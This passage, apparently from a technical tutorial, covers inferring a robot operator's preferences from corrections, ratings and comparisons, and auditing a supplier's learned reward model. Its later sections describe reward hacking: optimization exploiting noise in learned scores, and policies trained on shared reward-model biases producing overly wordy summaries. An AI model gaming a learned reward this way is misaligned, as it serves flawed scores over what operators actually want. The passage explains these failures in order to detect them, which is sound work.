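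The picking-up task had 384 successes, of which 201 were rated high, 66 medium and 117 low. If the ratings are right, they order 44,505 of the 73,536 pairs, or 61 percent. Fully ordering the runs would take more than 2,700 error-free comparisons. But the other 39 percent of pairs are ties within a grade, and more than half of the runs are in the top grade.

The engineers agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This shows that two people can apply the same criteria consistently, but not that the criteria match an operator's preferences. If all four tolerated mug grasps were smooth, direct and stable, Ana and Ben would both have to rate all four as high. To break that tie, an engineer would need criteria that distinguish between good grasps, such as gentleness or handle direction.

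Valle and colleagues also tested whether automatic measures could replace the engineers. One of the most consistent was the instability of the gripper's velocity, or how much its movement changes from one step to the next. This measure's Spearman correlation with the ratings ranged from 0.07 to 0.70 across the ten combinations of model and task with more than ten successes. The correlation was strongest for picking up objects, where it was above 0.55 for all three models.

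None of the measures captured whether an object ended up facing the wrong way, which the engineers considered serious because an open bottle might spill. When Valle and colleagues excluded runs rated low for this reason, the correlation for velocity instability rose from 0.38 to 0.48 for π₀, but only from 0.42 to 0.44 for SpatialVLA. Orientation was therefore only part of what the measure missed.

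Another measure tracked whether the gripper kept getting closer to its goal. It was the best at separating successes from failures, but its correlation with quality among the successes ranged from −0.39 to 0.54.

### What a correction reveals

Suppose Ana takes over during grasp E and finishes the job with grasp A, when she could also have used D. If people choose among the available grasps according to the logistic model with β = 10, Ana is about 74 times as likely to use A as D, while Ben is about 74 times as likely to use D as A. Ana's correction is therefore as informative as asking her to compare A and D directly, and it takes no extra time.

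This assumes that both grasps were equally easy to reach. If the gripper was 2 centimeters from the position for A and 10 from the position for D, Ben might have used A just to get the mug off the table. The log records where the gripper was, so an engineer can at least check whether A was closer.

The correction also came in an unusual situation, since Ana chose A when E was already going wrong, perhaps with the mug tilted and the gripper too low. If the learner scores each state separately, the correction changes the scores in that state but leaves A and D tied at the normal starting position, where the robot makes its choice.

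A learner can apply the correction more widely by assuming that quality is a weighted sum of the same features everywhere, as in the small car's score function. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) notes that several earlier methods rely on this assumption.

In the earlier cost example, the features were time and contact force, and w was the number of seconds Ana would wait to avoid one newton. Grasp A takes 6 seconds and 4 newtons, while D takes 3 seconds and 12 newtons. If she uses A when D is available, then

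6 + 4w < 3 + 12w

so w is greater than 3/8. If B was available too, w must be greater than 1/2, which is enough to put all four tolerated grasps in her order. A single correction would settle all six ties, at the normal starting position and anywhere else the robot measures time and force.

But the conclusion can be wrong if the list of features omits what the person cares about. Suppose Ben corrects E to D because D leaves the handle facing him. A learner whose only features are time and force will infer that w is less than 3/8 and that Ben is in a hurry. At a different table, it might choose an even faster grasp that leaves the handle facing away from him. Mehta and Losey designed their own method partly because fixed features work badly when someone wants to teach the robot something its designers didn't expect.

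### How far to trust corrections

Teegavarapu and colleagues compared eight participants' corrections with the actions the robot would have taken at the same moments. The human action had the higher estimated value in only 51.8 to 69.9 percent of corrections, depending on the participant. Reaching the goal took about 3.2 times as many steps after an average human action during a takeover as after the best action, compared with 1.9 times for ordinary demonstrations. In 30.1 percent of takeovers, the robot ended up further from success than when the human took control.

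These values measure skill rather than preference. But if corrections often fail to achieve what the operator plainly wants, they are probably also unreliable evidence about finer preferences. If corrections matched the operator's preferences at the same rates, raising the odds from even to 19 to 1 would take about 9 independent corrections at 69.9 percent and about 1,100 at 51.8 percent.

Operators may also correct the robot toward a different solution because they didn't realize what it was going to do. Teegavarapu and colleagues offer this as one reason their participants and the trained policy favored different solutions, such as left-side and right-side grasps. If Ana moves the gripper to the left side, she may prefer that side, or she may not have realized that the robot was about to make a good grasp from the right.

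An operator's skill also affects how useful the corrections are for training. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compares a skilled operator with an unskilled one on a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block. The skilled operator took 99 steps on average and the unskilled one 125. After an hour of training, HG-DAgger, which copies the corrections, had an average success rate of 63 percent, with a lower confidence bound as low as 40 percent. The paper's own method, SiLRI, stayed around 74 percent. The experiment used only one training run per operator, so it shows that skill can matter but doesn't reliably show how much.

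SiLRI estimates how consistent people are in each state and stays close to their average action only where they are consistent. When people hung a decorative knot on a hook, they picked up the knot in much the same way each time but moved less consistently when the task required precision. For someone studying preferences, this suggests giving more weight to corrections in states where operators can easily do what they intend. But Carla, who is indifferent among the tolerated grasps, might use a different one each time even if she is highly skilled, so an engineer shouldn't automatically treat inconsistency as error.

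Even skilled operators need time to adjust after taking control of a humanoid robot. *ROVE* reports that operators hesitated or pulled the robot's hand back while they adapted to its posture, before they made any progress. In its tests, a policy trained with HG-DAgger to copy all the corrections did worse than one trained only on demonstrations, and the robot often hesitated too.

*ROVE* therefore marks the end of this adjustment period and puts the penalty for the robot's failure there instead of at the start of the takeover. In a whiteboard-erasing test, this raised the success rate from 50 to 65 percent with other settings equal. Each policy had only 20 trials, so the difference is three successes, which is weak evidence for the exact placement. Still, anyone who infers preferences from corrections should probably ignore the operator's first movements and look at what they do once they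 have control.

### Reactions when nobody presses a button

An operator who tolerates a behavior may still show mild dislike of it. Candon (2025), in *Towards Better Robot Learners*, gives the example of someone who makes pizza with a robot and likes to put the pepperoni on before the cheese. When the robot hands over the cheese first, the person doesn't find this bad enough to press the "bad job" button, but rolls their eyes and sets the pepperoni aside.

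A reaction like this would help rank A and D, since neither provokes a takeover. The pizza example is hypothetical, though. Candon's summary of her earlier work reports that people's nonverbal behavior improved predictions of which agent behaviors they preferred in an interactive game, even though nobody had told them to be expressive. The summary doesn't give the size of the improvement. Another of her studies, which used data from two human-robot interactions, found that people's reactions also depend on what happened earlier in the interaction.

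That makes a single frown hard to interpret. Ana might frown during A because the robot dropped a mug a minute ago. Candon also notes that such signals vary between people, situations and cultures, so a learner would need some explicit answers from Ana to find out what her frowns mean.

Suppose Ana frowns during 30 percent of D grasps and 5 percent of A grasps, and the earlier history is the same for both. About 33 runs of each grasp would be enough to detect the difference. She would spend no extra time on this, but she would have to agree to a camera pointed at her face while she worked.

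Candon points out that giving explicit feedback interrupts people's work, and that they tend to give less of it as an interaction goes on. In one of her studies, people gave feedback sooner and more often when a robot reminded them just before changing its behavior. An engineer could have a robot give the same reminder when an update makes it switch from one tolerated grasp to another.

### Combining several kinds of feedback

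If the kinds of feedback are independent once we know the operator's preferences, we can multiply their effects on the odds. Suppose we start with even odds that the operator is Ana rather than Ben. The takeover flags don't change these odds. A correction that favors A and has a 60 percent chance of matching the operator's preference multiplies them by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Choosing A over D in a direct comparison multiplies them by 74. The odds are then about 110 to 1 for Ana, almost entirely because of the comparison.

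Mehta and Losey combine demonstrations, corrections and preferences without a fixed list of features. Their method generates altered versions of each movement the human makes and trains neural networks to score the original higher. When the human ranks several robot runs, the networks learn to reproduce that ranking. In a user study, people preferred working with robots that used this method, and those robots' movements matched the intended tasks better than the movements of robots using the other methods tested.

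The altered versions are close to what the human did, so if Ana demonstrates A, the networks learn that A is better than a slightly distorted A. D may involve a completely different approach to the mug and might never appear among the alternatives, so a demonstration can teach the robot to perform A well without teaching it that A is better than D. The ranking of A and D has to come from a direct comparison or from however the networks happen to generalize. Uninterrupted runs are not one of the three kinds of input, so the method doesn't count a lack of interruption as approval.

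### Spending a small query budget

An engineer who can't ask about every tie has to choose both the kind of feedback and the question.

| Feedback | Ties it can break | Extra work for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Any pair the operator watches | Two clips per answer |
| Rating | Pairs that get different grades | One clip per rating |
| Correction | The action used against others within reach | None |
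| Unprompted reaction | Pairs with different rates of visible annoyance | None, apart from some explicit answers for calibration |

Corrections and reactions cost the operator little, so it makes sense to use whatever the log already contains before asking anything. The value of a question then depends on whether the answer could change what the robot does:

gain = N · (expected quality with the answer − expected quality without it)

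N is the number of times the robot will face the choice. In both cases, we assume it uses the grasp with the highest expected quality.

At the earlier odds of 3 to 1 in favor of Ana over Ben, the robot should use A, with an expected quality of 0.84. If the engineer asks the operator to choose between A and D, the robot will use the grasp the operator picks. With β at 10, the answer is right 98.7 percent of the time, so the expected quality rises to 0.94, a gain of 0.10 for every mug.

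Asking about C and D instead doesn't help the robot choose a behavior, because it should use A whichever one the operator picks. The odds in favor of Ana rise to about 11 to 1 if the operator picks C and fall to about 1.1 to 1 if they pick D. Mehta and Losey's method can choose questions that reduce the robot's uncertainty about the reward, and this question does reduce it. But an engineer with time for only one question should ask about A and D.

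With more ties and a limited amount of the operator's time, the engineer can proceed as follows:

1. Leave out behaviors that the operator consistently interrupts, and group those that the operator couldn't tell apart, such as two versions of D that differ by a millimeter.
2. For each remaining tie, estimate how often the robot will face the choice and how much quality it might lose by choosing wrongly.
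3. Ask the question with the largest gain per minute of the operator's time. A tie about a glass that the robot handles once a month can usually wait.
4. Show new clips of the same pair later on to see how consistent the answers are, which gives an estimate of β. Also allow "no preference" as an answer, so that Carla doesn't have to invent one.
5. Update the odds after each answer, and stop when the best remaining question is no longer worth the operator's time.

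When there are many candidates, rating them first can reduce the number of comparisons. Finding the favorite among twenty tolerated grasps takes 19 error-free comparisons, or 38 clips at two per comparison. If Ana first rates all twenty and gives six the top grade, she needs only five comparisons to find the best of those six, for a total of 30 clips. If she gives all twenty the top grade, she still has to make all 19 comparisons, and the ratings have added 20 clips.

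## Test whether a learned ranking rests on evidence

Suppose a supplier delivers a reward model for the mug robot and claims it learned the operator's preferences from uninterrupted runs. The model ranks the grasps A, B, C, D, E. An engineer who doesn't know the operator's quality values can't check that order directly, but can find out what it is based on. The audit has four steps: refit the model, sort its rankings by the evidence behind them, test them on new human comparisons, and limit the damage from whatever is still unknown. The same steps work for a policy if the engineer treats the probability of each grasp as its score.

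### Refit the model

A random seed fixes the random choices in training a neural network, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, so a new seed can produce a different fit to the same log. Here are two fits the engineer might get from 100 attempts at each grasp. Both use a threshold of 0.50 and a 2 percent chance that any flag is wrong.

| Grasp | Takeovers in 100 attempts | Score with seed 1 | Score with seed 2 |
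|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| B | 0 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| C | 0 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| D | 0 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| E | 100 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Both fits give each of the 500 flags a probability of 0.98, so both have a log-likelihood of 500 × log 0.98 = −10.1. But they rank the four tolerated grasps in opposite orders, so the supplier's ranking of them depends on the seed.

The engineer should compare the fits on the tolerated behaviors only. Suppose there are five tolerated and five rejected behaviors, and two fits order each group at random. Their Kendall's τ over all ten behaviors still averages 25/45, or 0.56, because both fits agree on the 25 pairs with one behavior from each group, whose order the flags determine. Over the tolerated behaviors alone, τ averages zero.

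Changing the seed leaves the rest of the training setup the same, so the engineer should also vary the priors, for example by using a different prior policy, pretrained network or weight on contact force. A prior policy trained on the same takeovers doesn't count, since it adds no information about the ties.

For a more direct test, the engineer can penalize the model whenever it scores A above D, then retrain it. If the new fit explains the flags as well as the old one, the log doesn't determine how A and D rank. If training finds no such fit, the result is less conclusive, because training may have missed one that exists.

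### Why agreement between refits proves little

If the seed alone determined the order of A and D, all ten refits would agree only once in 512 tries. Agreement among ten seeds is therefore good evidence that something else determines the order, but the cause could be a bias that all the fits share. For example, D may look like E in the camera images, so every network gives D a low score. This would suit Ana, but the networks would rank D just as low for Ben, whose flags are identical to hers.

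*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves a general version of this for groups of language models that score answers. Each model's score is the answer's true quality plus an error. Adding any amount to the quality and subtracting the same amount from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged. So neither the scores nor the amount by which the models disagree can reveal an error that all the models share.

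Suppose ten refits all produce Ana's exact quality values. If the operator is Ana, the fits have no error. If the operator is Ben, every fit scores A too high by 0.43 and B too high by 0.20, and C and D too low by the same amounts. The fits agree perfectly in both cases.

Adding more fits helps little if their errors are similar. When J fits have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the error variance only as much as averaging this many independent fits would:

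J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

With 25 fits and a correlation of 0.8, the result is 1.2.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five language models that differed only in their seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times into a reward model. They repeated this for three tasks and three model sizes. Within each set of 25 reward models, accuracy on data like the training data had a standard deviation of only 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time on the two tasks with reported results. Reward models from the same pretraining run gave higher scores to each other's choices. An audit that refits a model by changing only the fine-tuning seed is therefore likely to miss some of the disagreement.

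Changing the pretrained network can reveal a more systematic bias. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama with the same human comparisons and settings. The models then scored every possible one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama versions ranked words about individual achievement and freedom relatively high, while the Gemma versions favored words about love and relationships. When the models were trained on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed only during the first third of training. Training on about 100,000 comparisons from another dataset largely removed the gap, but models built on a third network, Qwen, still differed from both.

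More data helped there because people had made relevant comparisons, but more uninterrupted runs with A and D would not have the same effect.

### Report a partial order

A list from first place to fifth doesn't show that only E's position is based on evidence. A partial order represents the evidence more accurately because it ranks some pairs and leaves the others unranked.

Decision analysts can produce one with a method called robust ordinal regression. *Ordinal regression revisited* (Greco, 2008) describes a version in which a person compares a few of the options, and a computer considers every additive value function that fits the answers. Such a function scores an option on each criterion separately and adds up the scores. *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024) defines two resulting relations. One option is necessarily preferred to another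 if it is at least as good under all the functions that fit, and possibly preferred if it is at least as good under at least one. In the mug log, A is necessarily preferred to E, while A and D are each possibly preferred to the other. As the person answers more questions, the necessary relation grows and the possible one shrinks, until they coincide.

*Supporting the robust ordinal regression approach to multiple criteria decision aiding* (Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco, 2021) includes an example that ranks ten countries on five measures of democracy. An analyst states three preferences, such as Malaysia over Mongolia, and the method settles 22 of the 45 pairs of countries. But 16 of those 22 follow solely from the assumption that a higher score on any measure is never worse. Three are the analyst's stated preferences, and the last three come from combining those preferences with the assumption.

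A report on the mug robot should include the same breakdown. Suppose the engineer assumes that the penalty for a grasp is its time plus w times its contact force, as in the earlier example, and that breakage records justify a w of at least 0.45 seconds per newton.

| Pairs | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D over E | Settled by the log | The flags, if the operator was attentive and applied one threshold |
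| A over C and D, B over C and D, C over D | Settled by an assumption | Only time and force matter, and w is at least 0.45 |
| A and B | Open | A is better if w is above 0.50, and B is better if it is below |

A reader who doubts the breakage records can cross out the second row and keep the first.

Arcidiacono and colleagues also look for a small set of value functions to show the person whose preferences are in question. All the functions agree on the settled pairs, and each open pair appears in both orders across the set. The ten-country example requires three functions. If all six pairs of tolerated grasps are open, the mug example requires only two, because Ana's and Ben's values put all six in opposite orders. The engineer can show the operator both rankings, explain that one favors gentle grasps and the other fast ones, and ask what is wrong with each.

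### Test the ranking on new comparisons

The next step is to test whether the model ranks tolerated behaviors as the operator does. The engineer collects comparisons that were not used to train the model, choose its priors or select the best fit, and counts how often the model predicts the operator's choice.

Both behaviors in each comparison have to come from the tolerated set. If the engineer instead drew 50 comparisons evenly from all ten pairs of mug grasps, 20 would involve E, which is outside that set. A model that had learned only to avoid E would get those 20 right and about half of the other 30, so its expected score would be 35 out of 50.

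A model that guesses on 50 independent comparisons within the tolerated set gets 32 or more right 3.2 percent of the time and 31 or more right 5.9 percent of the time. So 32 is the lowest score that beats chance at the 5 percent level in a one-sided test, which asks only whether the model does better than guessing.

Passing requires getting only 32 of 50 comparisons right, or 64 percent. Failing isn't conclusive, because a model that is right 60 percent of the time passes only 34 percent of such tests, while one that is right about 70 percent of the time passes 86 percent. To detect the weaker model four times out of five, the engineer would need about 150 comparisons.

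The comparisons also have to be independent. Asking Ana about A and D 50 times gives a good estimate of her opinion of that pair. But a model with a random ranking has an even chance of ordering the pair correctly, and if it does, it will score close to 50 out of 50. The engineer could instead divide 100 different uninterrupted runs into 50 pairs. The runs need to differ in many ways, because 100 recordings of the same four grasps test only six comparisons between grasps. A random order of four grasps gets all six right 4.2 percent of the time and at least five right 17 percent of the time, so the model has to get the whole order right to beat chance at the 5 percent level.

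The operator's own inconsistency limits how high a model can score. At the consistency assumed earlier, Ana picks C over D only 69 percent of the time, so even a model that matched her preferences exactly would often mispredict her answers about similar pairs.

Asking a stronger AI model for the answers would be cheaper, but it can mislead the audit in either direction. Afrin and Shihab show that if the stronger model makes independent errors, the models under test will appear to share an error they don't have. If the stronger model has the same bias as the models under test, its answers will match their mistakes and the audit will miss them.

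Accuracy at predicting interventions is no substitute for this test. The two fits from different seeds both predict every flag correctly, but for each of the six tolerated pairs, one of them must be wrong. In the earlier log with 60 interventions in 1,000 runs, a model that never predicts an intervention is right 94 percent of the time and ranks nothing. If the supplier's ranking relies on differences in takeover rates, the comparisons also test its assumptions about the noise.

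### Choose a behavior despite the remaining ties

The robot has to use some grasp even if the tests don't determine which grasp in a pair is preferred. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) gives a way to make that choice and to calculate how bad it could be. It starts from the feasible set, which extends the consistent set to any kind of feedback. Each piece of feedback is a constraint on the reward function, and the feasible set contains the functions that satisfy all the constraints. New feedback can therefore shrink the set but can't enlarge it.

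Most methods take an arbitrary function from this set and treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose the action whose worst possible loss is smallest:

choose x to minimize the largest value of L(u, x) over all u in the feasible set

L(u, x) is the loss from choosing x if u is the true quality function. For the mug, a natural loss is regret, the quality of the best grasp minus the quality of the grasp the robot uses.

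Suppose the engineer knows only that the quality of each tolerated grasp lies between 0.50 and 1. If the robot always uses A, its regret could be as high as 0.50, because A's quality could be 0.50 while another grasp's is 1. The same is true of B, C and D. Calculating this worst case requires only the two limits, not the true quality values that Pronovost and colleagues need to calculate their gap. The flags don't supply the limits, so the engineer needs another source for them.

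The robot can lower its worst-case average regret by mixing the grasps. If it uses each of the four equally often and only one has a quality of 1, its average quality is 0.625 and its average regret is 0.375. RLIF's entropy bonus produces this even split in the one-state example. But any single attempt can still fall short by 0.50, and a robot that mixes the grasps will sometimes use the operator's least favorite tolerated one.

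This table shows how further evidence about A changes the possible regret:

| Additional evidence | Constraint on quality | Largest regret with the best single grasp | Largest average regret with the best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All four between 0.50 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| The operator prefers A to D | u(A) ≥ u(D) | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| A reliable rating puts A in the top half of the range | u(A) ≥ 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
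| The operator corrects to A, and corrections are within 0.20 of the best | u(A) ≥ best − 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| The operator corrects to A, and corrections are always the best | u(A) ≥ all others | 0 | 0 |

The single comparison allows a robot that mixes grasps to drop D, but it doesn't help a robot that uses only one grasp, because B or C might still be much better than A.

The last two rows use different interpretations of the same correction. The stronger assumption lowers the calculated regret to zero, but if Ben used A in a hurry, the real regret would be 0.43. Lazzati and Metelli make the general point that a stricter assumption reduces the calculable error but may increase error that can't be calculated.

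A robust choice can also be a compromise that gives up some expected quality. If the operator must be either Ana or Ben, using only A or only D risks a regret of 0.43, while using only B or only C risks 0.35. But if the odds are 3 to 1 that the operator is Ana, A has the highest expected quality. Lazzati and Metelli consider the worst case because their setting has no probabilities for the reward functions, but an engineer with trustworthy odds should probably use them.

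Using two actions equally often is not always the safest choice. In one of the paper's examples, there are two possible cases. In the first, action A is worth 1 and action B is worth 0. In the second, A is worth slightly less than 1 and B is worth 1. The paper recommends using both actions equally often, which risks a regret of 0.50. If "slightly less than 1" means 0.9, always using A risks a regret of only 0.10.

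Lazzati and Metelli also built an algorithm, Rob-ReL, that estimates how much better one policy is than another. It finds the smallest and largest differences that the feasible set allows and returns the midpoint, so the error is at most half the range. In a simulated driving task with six pieces of feedback, the difference could be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. The algorithm returned 0.20, with a possible error of up to 0.82, and the true difference was 0.39. Using an arbitrary reward function from the set could have given an error as large as 1.64. The range included zero, so the six pieces of feedback did not establish which policy was better.

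### When a tie matters

An open tie can stay open if the possible regret is too small to matter, the operator has said that the behaviors are equally good, or the robot only has to avoid takeovers. It can also stay open if the robot will keep using a grasp that the operator has already compared with the alternatives and likes well enough.

Further optimization can make an unimportant difference in scores decisive. Suppose a learned reward gives A a score of 0.61 and D a score of 0.62, and the difference comes only from the seed. When ω is 0.1, a policy that chooses grasps in proportion to exp(score / ω) chooses D over A 52 percent of the time. If an engineer lowers ω to 0.001 to increase the policy's reward, it chooses A over D only about once in 22,000 times.

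Searching among more behaviors is risky for a similar reason, since the top-scoring behavior tends to be one whose score is too high. For errors that average zero and have roughly normal tails, Afrin and Shihab prove that the expected overestimate for the best-scoring of K candidates is at most √(2v log K), where v measures the spread of the errors. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.10, this limit rises from 0.17 for 4 candidates to 0.37 for 1,000.

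Averaging several reward models removes only the errors they don't share. Eisenstein and colleagues found that averaging reduced errors without eliminating them. When they trained language models to write summaries, for example, the summaries became too wordy because all the reward models overrated length.

A new task can also expose differences between reward models that the old task hid. Two models might both score A higher, one because it is gentle and the other because it leaves the handle facing the operator. With a mug that has no handle, only the first model would still score the gentle grasp higher. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) notes that training data hardly constrain a learned reward in situations they don't cover, where neural networks can produce falsely high scores. In its small simulated environments, averaging several reward networks greatly affected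 new policies trained on the finished reward but made no difference to the policy that had supplied the training data. A test on the original policy would therefore have missed the problem. After an update or a move to a new task, an engineer should draw the held-out comparisons from the robot's current behavior.
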